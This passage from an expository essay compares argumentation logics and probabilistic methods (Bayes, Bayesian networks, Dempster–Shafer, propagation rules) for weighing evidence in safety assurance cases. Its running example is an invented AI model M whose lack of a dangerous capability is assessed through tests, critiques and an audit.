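Priorities should not block every kind of attack. In ASPIC+, an undercut succeeds regardless of how the two arguments rank. This makes sense, because a large number of failed tests does not answer the objection that the testers never brought out M's full ability. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Prakken concludes more generally that a model of priorities cannot ignore the structure of arguments and the nature of the attack. A system that records only that one argument attacks another cannot determine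 whether a priority should matter.

Systems differ in how they treat a weaker argument's attack on a stronger one. Most discard it, but *ABA+* (2016), which builds arguments from assumptions, reverses it, so that the stronger argument attacks the weaker one. The choice makes no difference after entry 4, because the arguments already attack each other. It would matter for the audit's one-way attack on the critic's objection if an author ranked the objection higher. Discarding the attack would then leave both the audit and the objection accepted, although they contradict each other, while reversing it would reject the audit.

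### Strength and the weakest link

To compare two arguments, an author needs a rule for deriving each argument's strength from the strength of its parts. Pollock, the philosopher who named the types of defeater, proposed the *weakest-link* rule, under which an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or step. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines versions of this rule for ASPIC+, along with a *last-link* rule, which is based mainly on the final uncertain step.

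The choice can settle the status of the claim about M. Suppose an assessor rates each part of the two competing arguments from 1 (weak) to 4 (strong):

| | Developer's test argument | Outside tester's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | M failed every test: 4 | M succeeded once: 1 |
| Step to the conclusion | failure shows inability: 2 | success shows ability: 3 |

The developer's premise is strong because the test logs are good, but the step from it to the claim is doubtful. The outside tester's argument has a sound step but rests on an unconfirmed report. Under Pollock's rule, the developer's argument has strength 2 and the tester's has strength 1, so the developer's argument wins and the claim is justified. Under the last-link rule, the strengths are 2 and 3, so the tester's argument wins and the claim is defeated. ASPIC+'s own weakest-link rule compares premises with premises and steps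 with steps, and counts one argument as weaker only if it loses both comparisons. Here each argument wins one comparison, so neither outranks the other and the claim is contested.

When an argument has several premises, there is a further choice of how to compare sets of premises. In ASPIC+, the *elitist* comparison counts one set as weaker than a second if at least one premise in the first set is weaker than every premise in the second. The *democratic* comparison requires every premise in the first set to be weaker than some premise in the second. A pair of premises rated 4 and 1 is therefore weaker than a single premise rated 2 on the elitist comparison but not on the democratic one.

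For factual claims, the weakest-link idea seems better than the last-link one, because a sound final step cannot make an unreliable report reliable. But it ignores how many weak parts an argument has, which is a serious flaw. If each of ten independent premises has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. Pollock's rule gives an argument that needs all ten the same strength as an argument that needs only one. He accepted this because he did not think degrees of justification behave like probabilities. An assessor who wants to know how likely a safety claim is to be wrong has less reason to accept that result.

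### Whether weak reasons add up

Suppose three outside testers each report that M succeeded once, and each report is too weak by itself to outrank the developer's tests. Most people would take the three together more seriously than any one of them. Logicians call this *accrual*, and the grounded procedure doesn't allow for it. The developer's tests outrank each report separately, so they would defeat even a hundred such reports.

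Pollock denied that separate reasons for a claim automatically combine into stronger support. Whether two witnesses are more convincing than one depends on facts about the witnesses, and he imagined a community in which people confirm each other's stories only when the stories are invented. If agreement between reports does add weight, that further fact gives a new reason, separate from the individual reports.

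In 2005, Prakken proposed three principles for any account of accrual, the combining of reasons for the same conclusion. First, a combination of reasons can be weaker than one of its members. For example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be pleasant. Second, once someone has weighed the combination, its members no longer count separately. Otherwise, the heat alone could still justify not jogging. Third, flawed reasons must be left out of the combination.

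All three principles apply to the reports about M. If the three testers copied their instructions from the same website, their reports may amount to a single observation. If those instructions contained the missing step, the agreement between the reports suggests that M had help. An assessor who has judged the three reports together should not count any of them again. If one tester turns out to have supplied the missing step, the assessor has only two reports left to combine.

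Prakken built these principles into the logic. His system gathers every surviving argument for a conclusion into one combined argument, and any larger combination undercuts the smaller ones it contains. Someone must still specify how strong each combination is, because its strength does not follow from the individual arguments in it.

A simpler alternative, based on Pollock's view, is for the author to write a separate rule for each combination of reasons that matters. This works for two or three reasons, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 31 for five reasons to 1,023 for ten. Carneades, a program for weighing arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, attaches weights to premises and applies a standard of proof. Under its "preponderance of evidence" standard, a conclusion needs one surviving argument in its favour that outweighs every surviving argument against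 it. This standard does not solve the problem either, because three weak reports would still lose to one strong test argument.

Engineers have mostly dealt with this problem before the logical reasoning begins. Rushby's *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* separates steps that bring in evidence from steps that reason from one claim to another. Assessors weigh the evidence for a claim jointly, using probabilities where that helps and allowing for dependence between items. If the combined weight passes a threshold, the claim becomes a premise for ordinary logical reasoning. This seems the most practical answer, although a written record then needs help from probability when several weak reasons bear on one claim.

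### Counting the doubts that have gone

The claim about M has the same status after entry 1 as after entry 5. A reader cannot tell from the status that the claim stood after entry 1 only because nobody had yet objected, and that by entry 5 it had survived two challenges.

Eliminative argumentation includes this history in the result. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it from eliminative induction, an idea associated with Francis Bacon, which holds that a claim gains support as people rule out the ways it could be false. Bloomfield and colleagues call it a negative argument, in which the developer tries to refute the claim that a system is unsafe instead of showing that it is safe. The developer divides that claim into specific possibilities, such as "the software may crash while running", and looks for evidence against each one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite successful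 uses on real systems, and engineers have also tried the method at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a positive argument, because showing that a system is safe seems better than showing only that it is "not unsafe". They admit that the difference is smaller than it looks. An argument that works through a list of hazards actually shows that the people making it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Inability claims are already negative, so the eliminative form suits them. The developer of M would list the ways in which M might have the ability after all and try to rule out each one.

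A score such as 3|4 means that three of four listed doubts have been removed, not that confidence is 75%. The notation comes from "Baconian" probability, in which support for a claim grows with the number of challenges it has survived and scores do not follow the standard rules of probability.

The count depends on how an author divides up the doubts. Suppose the audit found that M's testers had used good instructions, suitable tools and enough repeated attempts, but had not tried extra training. Three authors could record this same evidence differently. One lists four doubts and reports 3|4. Another lists only the doubt that elicitation was inadequate, which the audit did not fully remove, and reports 0|1. A third splits the three answered doubts into nine smaller ones and reports 9|10. An author can also improve the figure by adding trivial doubts that are easy to remove, and the count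 does not measure how serious the remaining doubt is.

This makes the numbers useless for comparing one case with another, though they still have some value for tracking progress on a fixed list. The list is more useful than the count, because a reader can see from it that nobody has tried extra training, and a tester can then try it.

### When to stop looking for doubts

No one can list every possible doubt about a system, so developers and assessors need a rule for when to stop. Assurance 2.0 requires the justification for a system to be *indefeasible*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this means assessors must have considered and countered all reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They call this the "stopping criterion" for both developing and evaluating a case.

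Rushby takes the idea from the theory of knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a justification for her belief, but she would abandon it if she learned that the clock had stopped. She should have considered whether the clock was working.

Rushby separates weak evidence from missing evidence. Too few tests make an assessor less confident in a claim, and probabilities can express how much less. An overlooked hazard or an unexamined way the argument could fail is worse, because nobody knows how serious the gap is, and confidence collapses when somebody finds it. Developers can reduce this risk by recording how they searched for hazards, who did the work, and how well the method has performed before. Assessors can then weigh the search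 as evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

By this test, the claim about M was not ready for acceptance after entry 3, although the grounded procedure labelled it justified. Any credible report of a success would have changed the verdict, and the next entry was such a report. LARA's status is based on the objections already in the record, while assessors applying the stopping rule must judge the objections that might still arrive.

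Rushby acknowledges that the rule may be too demanding for self-driving cars and other systems that learn, because neither their internal workings nor their surroundings are fully predictable. He would still keep it because it makes developers try to think of everything. Bloomfield and Rushby add that it may be impossible to build a case afterwards for a system based on machine learning, because it may lack the kind of design that gives reasons to believe it is safe.

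Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, meaning how likely the doubt is to be correct multiplied by how bad the consequences would be:

- A *significant* doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern by itself, so it cannot remain.
- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many doubts like it could exceed the threshold together.
- A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if the developers keep its number and combined severity below the threshold.
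- *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them, because their consequences are trivial.

In a finished case, every remaining doubt must be negligible, or minor and manageable. Doubts that are minor individually may be unmanageable together. For example, a car's vision system might misread many kinds of scene, each very rarely, and still make mistakes often overall. If it misreads only isolated frames and reads the frames before and after them correctly, the errors may be harmless.

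Bloomfield and Rushby also identify the sources of residual doubts. If the main claim of a case is false, the argument must have failed in at least one of three ways. It may have left out a possibility, as when a system designed to survive two faults meets a third. The evidence may not establish what the developers thought it did. Or a reasoning step may not apply in this setting. The probability that the claim is false is therefore no greater than the sum of the probabilities of these three kinds of failure, provided the assessors have correctly identified all the residual doubts. If assessors suspect that a reasoning step is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to investigate it rather than treat it as a residual doubt.

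For most of these doubts nobody can calculate the risk exactly, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on expert review to set the threshold and judge which doubts fall below it. In their later report, they describe the acceptable doubts more strictly, as those "shown to pose negligible risk". The difference would matter for M. Suppose the audit left one elicitation method untried. Even if an assessor thought the method was unlikely to work, the doubt may still be significant, because being wrong about a dangerous ability could have severe consequences. The developer would then have to try the method or narrow the claim before calling the case finished.

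## Combining the evidence into one probability

The grounded procedure dropped the word "mostly" from the audit of model M and could not combine three weak reports. An assessor who works with probabilities can account for "mostly" and combine the reports, but only after someone supplies the numbers.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with *odds*. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, and odds of 4 convert back to a probability as 4/(4 + 1). For a claim C and evidence E, the rule is

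P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

The vertical bar means "given". The right side multiplies the *prior* odds (the odds before the evidence) by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the *posterior* odds, the odds after the evidence. Suppose a model that lacks an ability always fails a test, and a model that has it fails one time in ten. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 in favour of the claim that the model lacks the ability, whatever the assessor believed beforehand.

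The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby use such measures to check whether a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite, and only then estimate how probable the claim is given the evidence. They check first because a high posterior probability may come entirely from the prior. Someone who is 99% sure that a program is correct will still be 99% sure after it passes a test that every program passes.

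*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, which concerns a criminal appeal, points out that the ratio by itself measures what evidence is worth only if the two hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. A claim and its negation always do, but it is easy to compare a claim with only part of its negation by mistake.

With several pieces of evidence, the ratio has to cover all of them jointly. For two pieces it breaks down as

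[P(E₁ | C) / P(E₁ | not C)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, C) / P(E₂ | E₁, not C)].

The right-hand factor measures what E₂ adds for someone who already knows E₁. An assessor can replace it with the ratio for E₂ alone only if E₁ does not change the probability of E₂, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If each of the three weak reports favours ability by ten to one and the testers worked independently, the reports together favour it by a thousand to one. But if all three testers copied the same instructions, the second and third reports may add almost nothing.

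Lawyers use the term "dependence neglect" for the mistake of multiplying probabilities as if dependent pieces of evidence were independent. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) agrees that Bayesian thinking helps people avoid this mistake. But in response to two proposals to analyse a whole criminal case this way, he argues that it is not feasible, partly because of serious problems in assigning actual numbers to the probabilities and priors.

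### The probabilities for model M

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. The claim is that M lacks the ability to do the dangerous task unaided, and the assessor starts with a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1. If M lacks the ability, it always fails the tests. If M has the ability, it still fails the whole series 10% of the time when the elicitation is sound, and always when the elicitation is poor. Let q be the probability, before anyone sees the test results, that the elicitation was poor. A model with the ability then fails every test with probability

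(1 − q) × 0.1 + q × 1.

Entry 1 records the failed tests. The assessor has not considered that the elicitation might be poor, so q is 0. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, and the probability that M lacks the ability rises to 10/11, or 0.909.

Entry 2 records the critic's objection, which adds no new fact about M but persuades the assessor that there is a 40% chance that the elicitation was poor. A model with the ability would now fail every test with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46. The likelihood ratio drops to 1/0.46, about 2.2, and the probability that M lacks the ability drops to 0.685.

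*Entry 3, the audit.* The assessor lowers q from 0.4 to 0.1, which treats the audit's finding as six times more probable if the elicitation was sound than if it was poor. The chance that a capable model fails becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and the probability recovers to 0.840. It stays below 0.909 because the audit found the elicitation only "mostly" sound.

*Entry 4, the outside tester's report.* The probability of such a report is 0.5 if M has the ability and 0.05 if M lacks it. The second figure is above zero because a tester can make a scoring mistake or give help without mentioning it. The ratio, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, divides the odds that M lacks the ability by ten, and the probability falls to 0.345.

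*Entry 5, the missing step.* Once the assessor knows that the tester supplied the missing step, the report is equally probable whether or not M has the ability, so its ratio becomes 1 and the probability returns to 0.840. An assessor who thinks that testers mostly help when a model gets stuck could set the probability a little higher, because needing help would suggest that M cannot manage alone.

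The table repeats the calculation for two other assessors, who accept all the same likelihoods but start from different priors.

| After entry | Combined likelihood ratio | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M fails every test | 10 | 0.714 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| 2. Critic doubts the elicitation | 2.17 | 0.352 | 0.685 | 0.951 |
| 3. Audit finds it mostly sound | 5.26 | 0.568 | 0.840 | 0.979 |
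| 4. Outsider reports a success | 0.53 | 0.116 | 0.345 | 0.826 |
| 5. M had help | 5.26 | 0.568 | 0.840 | 0.979 |

The three assessors agree on the strength of every piece of evidence, but their different priors lead to final probabilities ranging from 0.568 to 0.979. For a claim about a new kind of model, it is hard to say whose prior was right. An assessor who publishes the likelihood ratios along with the final probability lets readers apply their own prior.

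Pollock's types of defeater affect the calculation differently. The critic's objection is an undercut, so it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Even if the assessor became certain that the elicitation was poor, the probability would fall only to its starting value of 0.5. The tester's report is a rebuttal, so it can lower the probability below 0.5, as it does at entry 4.

But the undercut could enter the calculation only through q, and somebody had to think of q. At entry 1 the assessor in effect compared "M lacks the ability" with "M has the ability and the testers elicited it properly". This left out the possibility that M has the ability and the testers elicited it poorly, so the ratio of 10 overstated the evidence. Leaving it out amounts to setting q to 0, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. The assessor therefore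 moved q from 0 to 0.4 by changing the model by hand in response to the critic, not by applying Bayes' rule.

A more careful assessor would have given poor elicitation some probability from the start. Assessors can also reserve some probability for flaws nobody has thought of, but they then have to estimate how likely the failed tests would be given a flaw they cannot describe.

The variable q also shows how large the error can be when dependent results are treated as independent. Suppose that after entry 2 the developer's testers run the series nine more times with the same method, and M fails every time. Multiplying the ratio of 2.17 by itself ten times gives odds of more than 2,300, or a probability of 99.96% that M lacks the ability. But if the method was poor in the first series, it was poor in all ten. A capable model would fail all ten with probability 0.6 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.4, which is practically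 0.4. The correct ratio is therefore 2.5 and the probability is 0.714. Further failures with the same method would leave it there, but an audit or a second team with a different method could raise it.

A related mistake in estimating q is to count the failures twice. M is certain to fail if the elicitation is poor but might succeed if it is sound, so the failures make poor elicitation more likely. After entry 2, the probability that the elicitation was poor, given that M failed, is 0.4/0.73, or about 0.55. An assessor would make this mistake by putting 0.55 back into the formula as q.

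### Bayesian networks

With five pieces of evidence and one hidden variable, an assessor can do this arithmetic on paper. For larger problems, people use a *Bayesian network*, also called a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the points with arrows leading into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to build these networks and pass probabilities through them. *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* describes later attempts to evaluate digital evidence this way.

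Bloomfield and Rushby use one to ask how much passing its tests shows about a program. There are four quantities, each either good or bad:

- the specification, which says what the program should do;
- the program itself;
- the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether the program's output in a test is right;
- the test result.

The developers derive both the program and the oracle from the specification, so arrows run from the specification to each of them. The test result depends on the program and the oracle. A mistake in the specification can make both the program and the oracle wrong, so that the oracle accepts the faulty output. The arrows represent this danger, which a list of separate probabilities would leave out.

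Four yes-or-no quantities have 16 possible combinations, so without the diagram an assessor would need 15 separate probabilities. The network needs nine: one for the specification, two each for the program and the oracle, and four for the test result. The probability of any combination is the product of the matching entries:

P(specification) × P(program | specification) × P(oracle | specification) × P(result | program, oracle).

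Bloomfield and Rushby assume a 99% chance that the specification is correct. If it is, the program is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If it is not, these probabilities fall to 50% and 2%. They then use a software tool to fix one quantity and see how the others change. A correct program passes its tests 98.53% of the time and a faulty one 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3. Passing raises the probability that the program is correct only from 98.5% to 99.49%. A program that fails its tests still has a 59.21% chance of being correct, so most rejections are mistakes.

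Experiments with the network suggest that the oracle is the weak part. An oracle is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a fifth quantity, which is whether assessors are highly confident that the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. They suppose that confidence is high 95% of the time for a correct specification and 20% for an incorrect one. If developers must reach high confidence before testing, the chance of accepting a faulty program falls from 33.07% to 13.33%. The chance of accepting a correct one rises slightly to 99.45%, and the chance that a rejected program is correct drops to 36.33%.

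Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the input probabilities. The published results do not quite follow from those inputs, which a reader can discover only by redoing the calculation. Reworking the example with the printed tables gives a fall from 13.7% to 7.6%. The published figures require a faulty program to pass 85.7% of the time when the oracle is bad, but the table has 30%. The requirement helps in both versions, removing about 60% of the wrong acceptances in the published version and about 45% in the reworked one.

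In their view, the relationships matter more than the values, and exploring them helps developers decide what evidence to collect next. That seems right for this example, where the useful result is the advice to examine the specification before testing. But it would be a weak defence of a network if someone quoted its output as the probability that a system is safe.

They also warn that nobody can produce a good network automatically from a safety case, because the case does not record how its subclaims depend on one another. Building the network "requires a creative act". They criticise a method by Denney, Pai and Habli that generates a network from the argument, because it only connects each claim to the claim above it and leaves out the dependencies, which are the main reason to use a network.

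For model M, the test results would depend on M's ability and on the elicitation, the audit's finding would depend on the elicitation, and the outside report would depend on M's ability and on whether M had help. Drawing these dependencies forces the assessor to ask whether the outside tester used the developer's instructions, which would require another arrow. But it also adds more probabilities to estimate. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on five other yes-or-no quantities needs 32 probabilities, and most people would struggle to give even a few of them confidently.

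Barrett and colleagues point out that, of 19 practitioners interviewed, only one had a good opinion of quantitative methods. That practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. This is weak evidence that experts can do so, because it comes from one person.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

An assessor who knows nothing about M might start at 0.5, and so might one who knows from long experience that half of all similar models can do the task. The number doesn't show how much each assessor knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives an example with two coins. Sophia knows that a euro coin is fair and knows almost nothing about an ancient coin, yet her probability of heads may well be 0.5 for both.

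*Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Cyra and Górski use to rate arguments, tries to keep ignorance separate from disbelief. Shafer recalls that it began when Arthur Dempster generalised a statistical method of Ronald Fisher's and obtained probabilities that did not add up in the usual way. Shafer developed these ideas in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Sentz and Ferson (2002) give an engineering reason for using the theory in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. In their example, an expert thinks there is a 0.3 probability that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about B and C, the only other candidates. The usual approach splits the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C 0.35 each, which is far more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the expert assign the 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it between them.

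The theory distributes a total of 1, called *mass*, over sets of possibilities. For a single claim, mass can go on the claim, on its negation, or on "either", which leaves it uncommitted. The *belief* in a claim is the mass that directly supports it. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its negation, which equals the belief in the claim plus the uncommitted mass. The uncommitted mass represents ignorance. If it is zero, belief and plausibility are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

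The invented numbers for M can be read this way. After entry 2, the failed tests are evidence about M's ability only if the elicitation was sound (0.6) and M would not have failed anyway by bad luck (0.9). That puts a mass of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on "M lacks the ability" and leaves 0.46 uncommitted. The outside tester's report puts 0.9 on "M has the ability" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

| After entry | Probability that M lacks the ability (prior 0.5) | Belief | Plausibility |
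|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1. M fails every test | 0.909 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2. Critic doubts the elicitation | 0.685 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3. Audit finds it mostly sound | 0.840 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4. Outsider reports a success | 0.345 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 5. M had help | 0.840 | 0.81 | 1 |

This record has an advantage over a single probability because a reader can tell an undercut from a rebuttal by the numbers alone. When the critic objects, belief falls but plausibility stays at 1, because the objection is no evidence that M can do the task. When the tester reports a success, both fall. The single probability's fall from 0.909 to 0.685 does not distinguish the two cases.

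The difficulties begin at entry 4, where the assessor has to combine two pieces of evidence that conflict. *Dempster's rule* multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. The failed tests and the audit give 0.81 to "lacks" and 0.19 to "either", while the report gives 0.9 to "has" and 0.1 to "either". The products are:

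- lacks: 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081
- has: 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.171
- either: 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019
- conflict ("lacks" against "has"): 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729

The rule discards the conflict and divides the other three masses by their total, 0.271, which gives 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07. Oddly, although the two sources strongly contradict each other, the uncommitted mass has fallen from 0.19 to 0.07, as if the assessor now knew more about M than before.

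The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, according to Sentz and Ferson. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they disagree, which makes a brain tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

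The result comes partly from taking the doctors' certainty at face value. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right about that, only the tumour is left, and ordinary probability gives the same answer when an assessor multiplies the doctors' figures as independent likelihoods. Sentz and Ferson describe a remedy of Shafer's, in which the analyst first *discounts* each source according to its reliability. If the analyst moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "any diagnosis" before applying the rule, the tumour drops to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each.

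Other researchers have replaced the rule. Ronald Yager's version treats the conflicting mass as ignorance and adds it to the uncommitted part. Another option is simply to average the masses from the two sources. For M at entry 4, the three rules give the following results:

| Rule | Belief that M lacks the ability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Yager | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.55 |

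For a safety claim, Yager's rule seems to give the most sensible result, since its wide interval comes closest to "contested". But the choice of rule affected the result at least as much as the evidence did, so an assessor who saw the results first could pick the rule that gives the conclusion they want. Sentz and Ferson advise choosing a rule based on how conflict should count in the particular application, and that choice needs to be made before the calculation.

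Dempster's rule also assumes that its sources are independent, so changing how it treats conflict doesn't remove the problem of dependence. Counting the failed tests twice, at 0.54 each time, raises belief to 0.79, and counting them ten times raises it to 0.9996. This is the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratio for ten runs of one doubtful method. Researchers have since devised rules for overlapping sources, so an assessor must choose among more rules.

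Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of competing rules as a sign that nobody has settled the details satisfactorily. They accept that such theories may be plausible for judging evidence, but reject them for the reasoning built on that evidence in a safety case, because they want the logic checked before anyone calculates confidence. How to carry confidence up through the argument is a separate problem, and Graydon and Holloway tested a dozen ways of doing it.

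Philosophers still disagree about how to represent ignorance. The main alternative is *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions, like the differing opinions of a committee's members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most authors think this approach is more general, because any Dempster–Shafer belief function can be rewritten as such a set, but some sets cannot be rewritten as belief functions. Smith (2022) argues that belief functions nonetheless better capture the idea that degrees of belief should respect the evidence.

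A developer must eventually release the model or hold it back, so both approaches have to support a decision. In one version of Dempster–Shafer theory, the *transferable belief model*, people keep their beliefs in the richer form and convert them into ordinary probabilities only when they have to bet. If the conversion splits the uncommitted mass equally, the claim about M after entry 2 gets 0.54 + 0.23 = 0.77. The assessor then has a single number again, and it depends on an assumption about how to divide the uncommitted mass.

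Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, cite earlier findings that the extra effort of quantitative methods keeps practitioners from adopting them. They used data from published case studies to model how the number of decisions and the effort grow with the size of an argument under Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and a third method called Certus. Certus had the highest worst-case decision complexity but took less effort on average than the other two.

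## Carrying probabilities up a structured argument

A safety case can contain dozens of claims, and few assessors could supply all the probabilities for a Bayesian network that covers them. A simpler approach is to estimate confidence in the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, and then apply a rule at each step to calculate confidence in the claim above. Engineers call this *propagation*. Bloomfield and Rushby give several rules, each suited to a different kind of step. Choosing the wrong rule can distort the result more than a modest error in the estimates.

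### From the evidence to the lowest claims

Of the two claims that bring evidence into an Assurance 2.0 case, Bloomfield and Rushby usually treat the measurement as certain, because it only states what the evidence is. The doubt lies in the interpretation and its sideclaim, so they calculate

confidence in the interpretation = P(interpretation | measurement) × confidence in the sideclaim.

The assessors estimate the conditional probability, and confidence in the sideclaim comes from its own supporting argument. Higher in the argument, confidence in a claim with a single subclaim is calculated in much the same way, with an extra factor for the strength of the inference. If confidence is 0.8 in the subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and the factor is 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. The factor is 1 unless an assessor changes it. Barrett and colleagues object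 that such changes are ad hoc and make assessments hard to reproduce, and they would at least require assessors to justify them in writing.

With the earlier invented numbers, an assessor is 90.9% sure that model M lacks the dangerous ability if the elicitation was sound, and the audit makes the assessor 90% sure that it was. The formula gives a probability of 0.909 × 0.9 = 0.818 that M lacks the ability. The full Bayesian calculation gave 0.840 because it also counted the chance that the elicitation was poor and M lacks the ability anyway. Multiplying by confidence in a sideclaim gives a cautious figure because it leaves out the cases where the argument fails but the claim is true.

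### When the parent claim needs every subclaim

Suppose a claim holds only if all its subclaims hold. It then fails if at least one of them fails, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of their separate doubts. This gives the *sum of doubts* rule:

doubt in the parent ≤ the sum of the doubts in the subclaims.

If the sum is more than 1, the rule gives a confidence of 0. The rule assumes nothing about how the subclaims depend on one another, so it suits an assessor who suspects a connection between them but cannot describe it. The result is the lowest confidence consistent with the estimates.

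If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can instead multiply their confidences (the *product* rule). If each subclaim depends on the ones before it, the right rule is the *conditional chain*, which is confidence in the first, times confidence in the second given the first, times confidence in the third given both. This rule is exact, but the assessor has to estimate the conditional probabilities.

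Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum-of-doubts and product rules for every step. They now keep them for special cases and as warning signs, because confidence at the top of a large argument always came out very low, whatever the argument's shape. Barrett and colleagues add that under both rules a new claim with any doubt lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one.

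The complaint is only partly fair, because if a system is safe only when forty things are true, the doubts about them add up. The score is misleadingly low when a developer has split one large step into several smaller, better justified ones and the assessor hasn't assigned less doubt to each.

### When subclaims remove doubt in different ways

Sometimes the subclaims are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby return to the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, both support this claim. They picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area. Each method eliminates part of the area, and the remaining doubt is the part that neither eliminates.

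Under the *diversity* rule, if the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is the product of their separate doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Dempster's rule uses the same arithmetic when two sources support a claim and neither supports its negation. Independence matters a great deal at low confidence. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% under the diversity rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same doubts, to 98%, if they eliminate no doubts in common.

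If one subclaim eliminates everything another does, the weaker one adds nothing, and confidence in the parent claim equals confidence in the stronger subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *containment*. They see little use for the rule outside such cases, but it gives a cautious figure when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent.

In their own example, the sideclaim is that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in it, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but adding good evidence should not make an assessor less confident in this way. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the assessor still has the testing, so the containment rule applies and gives 95%. Weighting the two possibilities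 gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

### When each subclaim covers part of the problem

The last rule covers what Bloomfield and Rushby call the *partitioned* case, where subclaims divide the problem between them, for instance by hazard or operating condition. They average the confidences in the subclaims, weighting each by its share of the total concern. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

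This rule works only if the 80% means that the evidence has removed 80% of the original concern about that part. If it instead means an 80% probability that the system handles everything in that part, the probability that the system is safe can't be more than 80%, because a safe system has to handle all three parts. The average of 90.5% would then be too high. Assessors could easily make this mistake, because Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the probability that it is true.

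### The same three subclaims under each rule

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step with three subclaims, held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are these confidences and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the corresponding doubts.

| Rule | Calculation | Suitable when | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | all must hold, dependence unknown | 0.55 |
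| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | all must hold, independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | each builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
| Simple average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | equal, separate parts of the problem | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | unequal, separate parts | 0.865 |
| Containment | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | the strongest covers the others | 0.9 |
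| Diversity | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | independent reasons for one conclusion | 0.997 |

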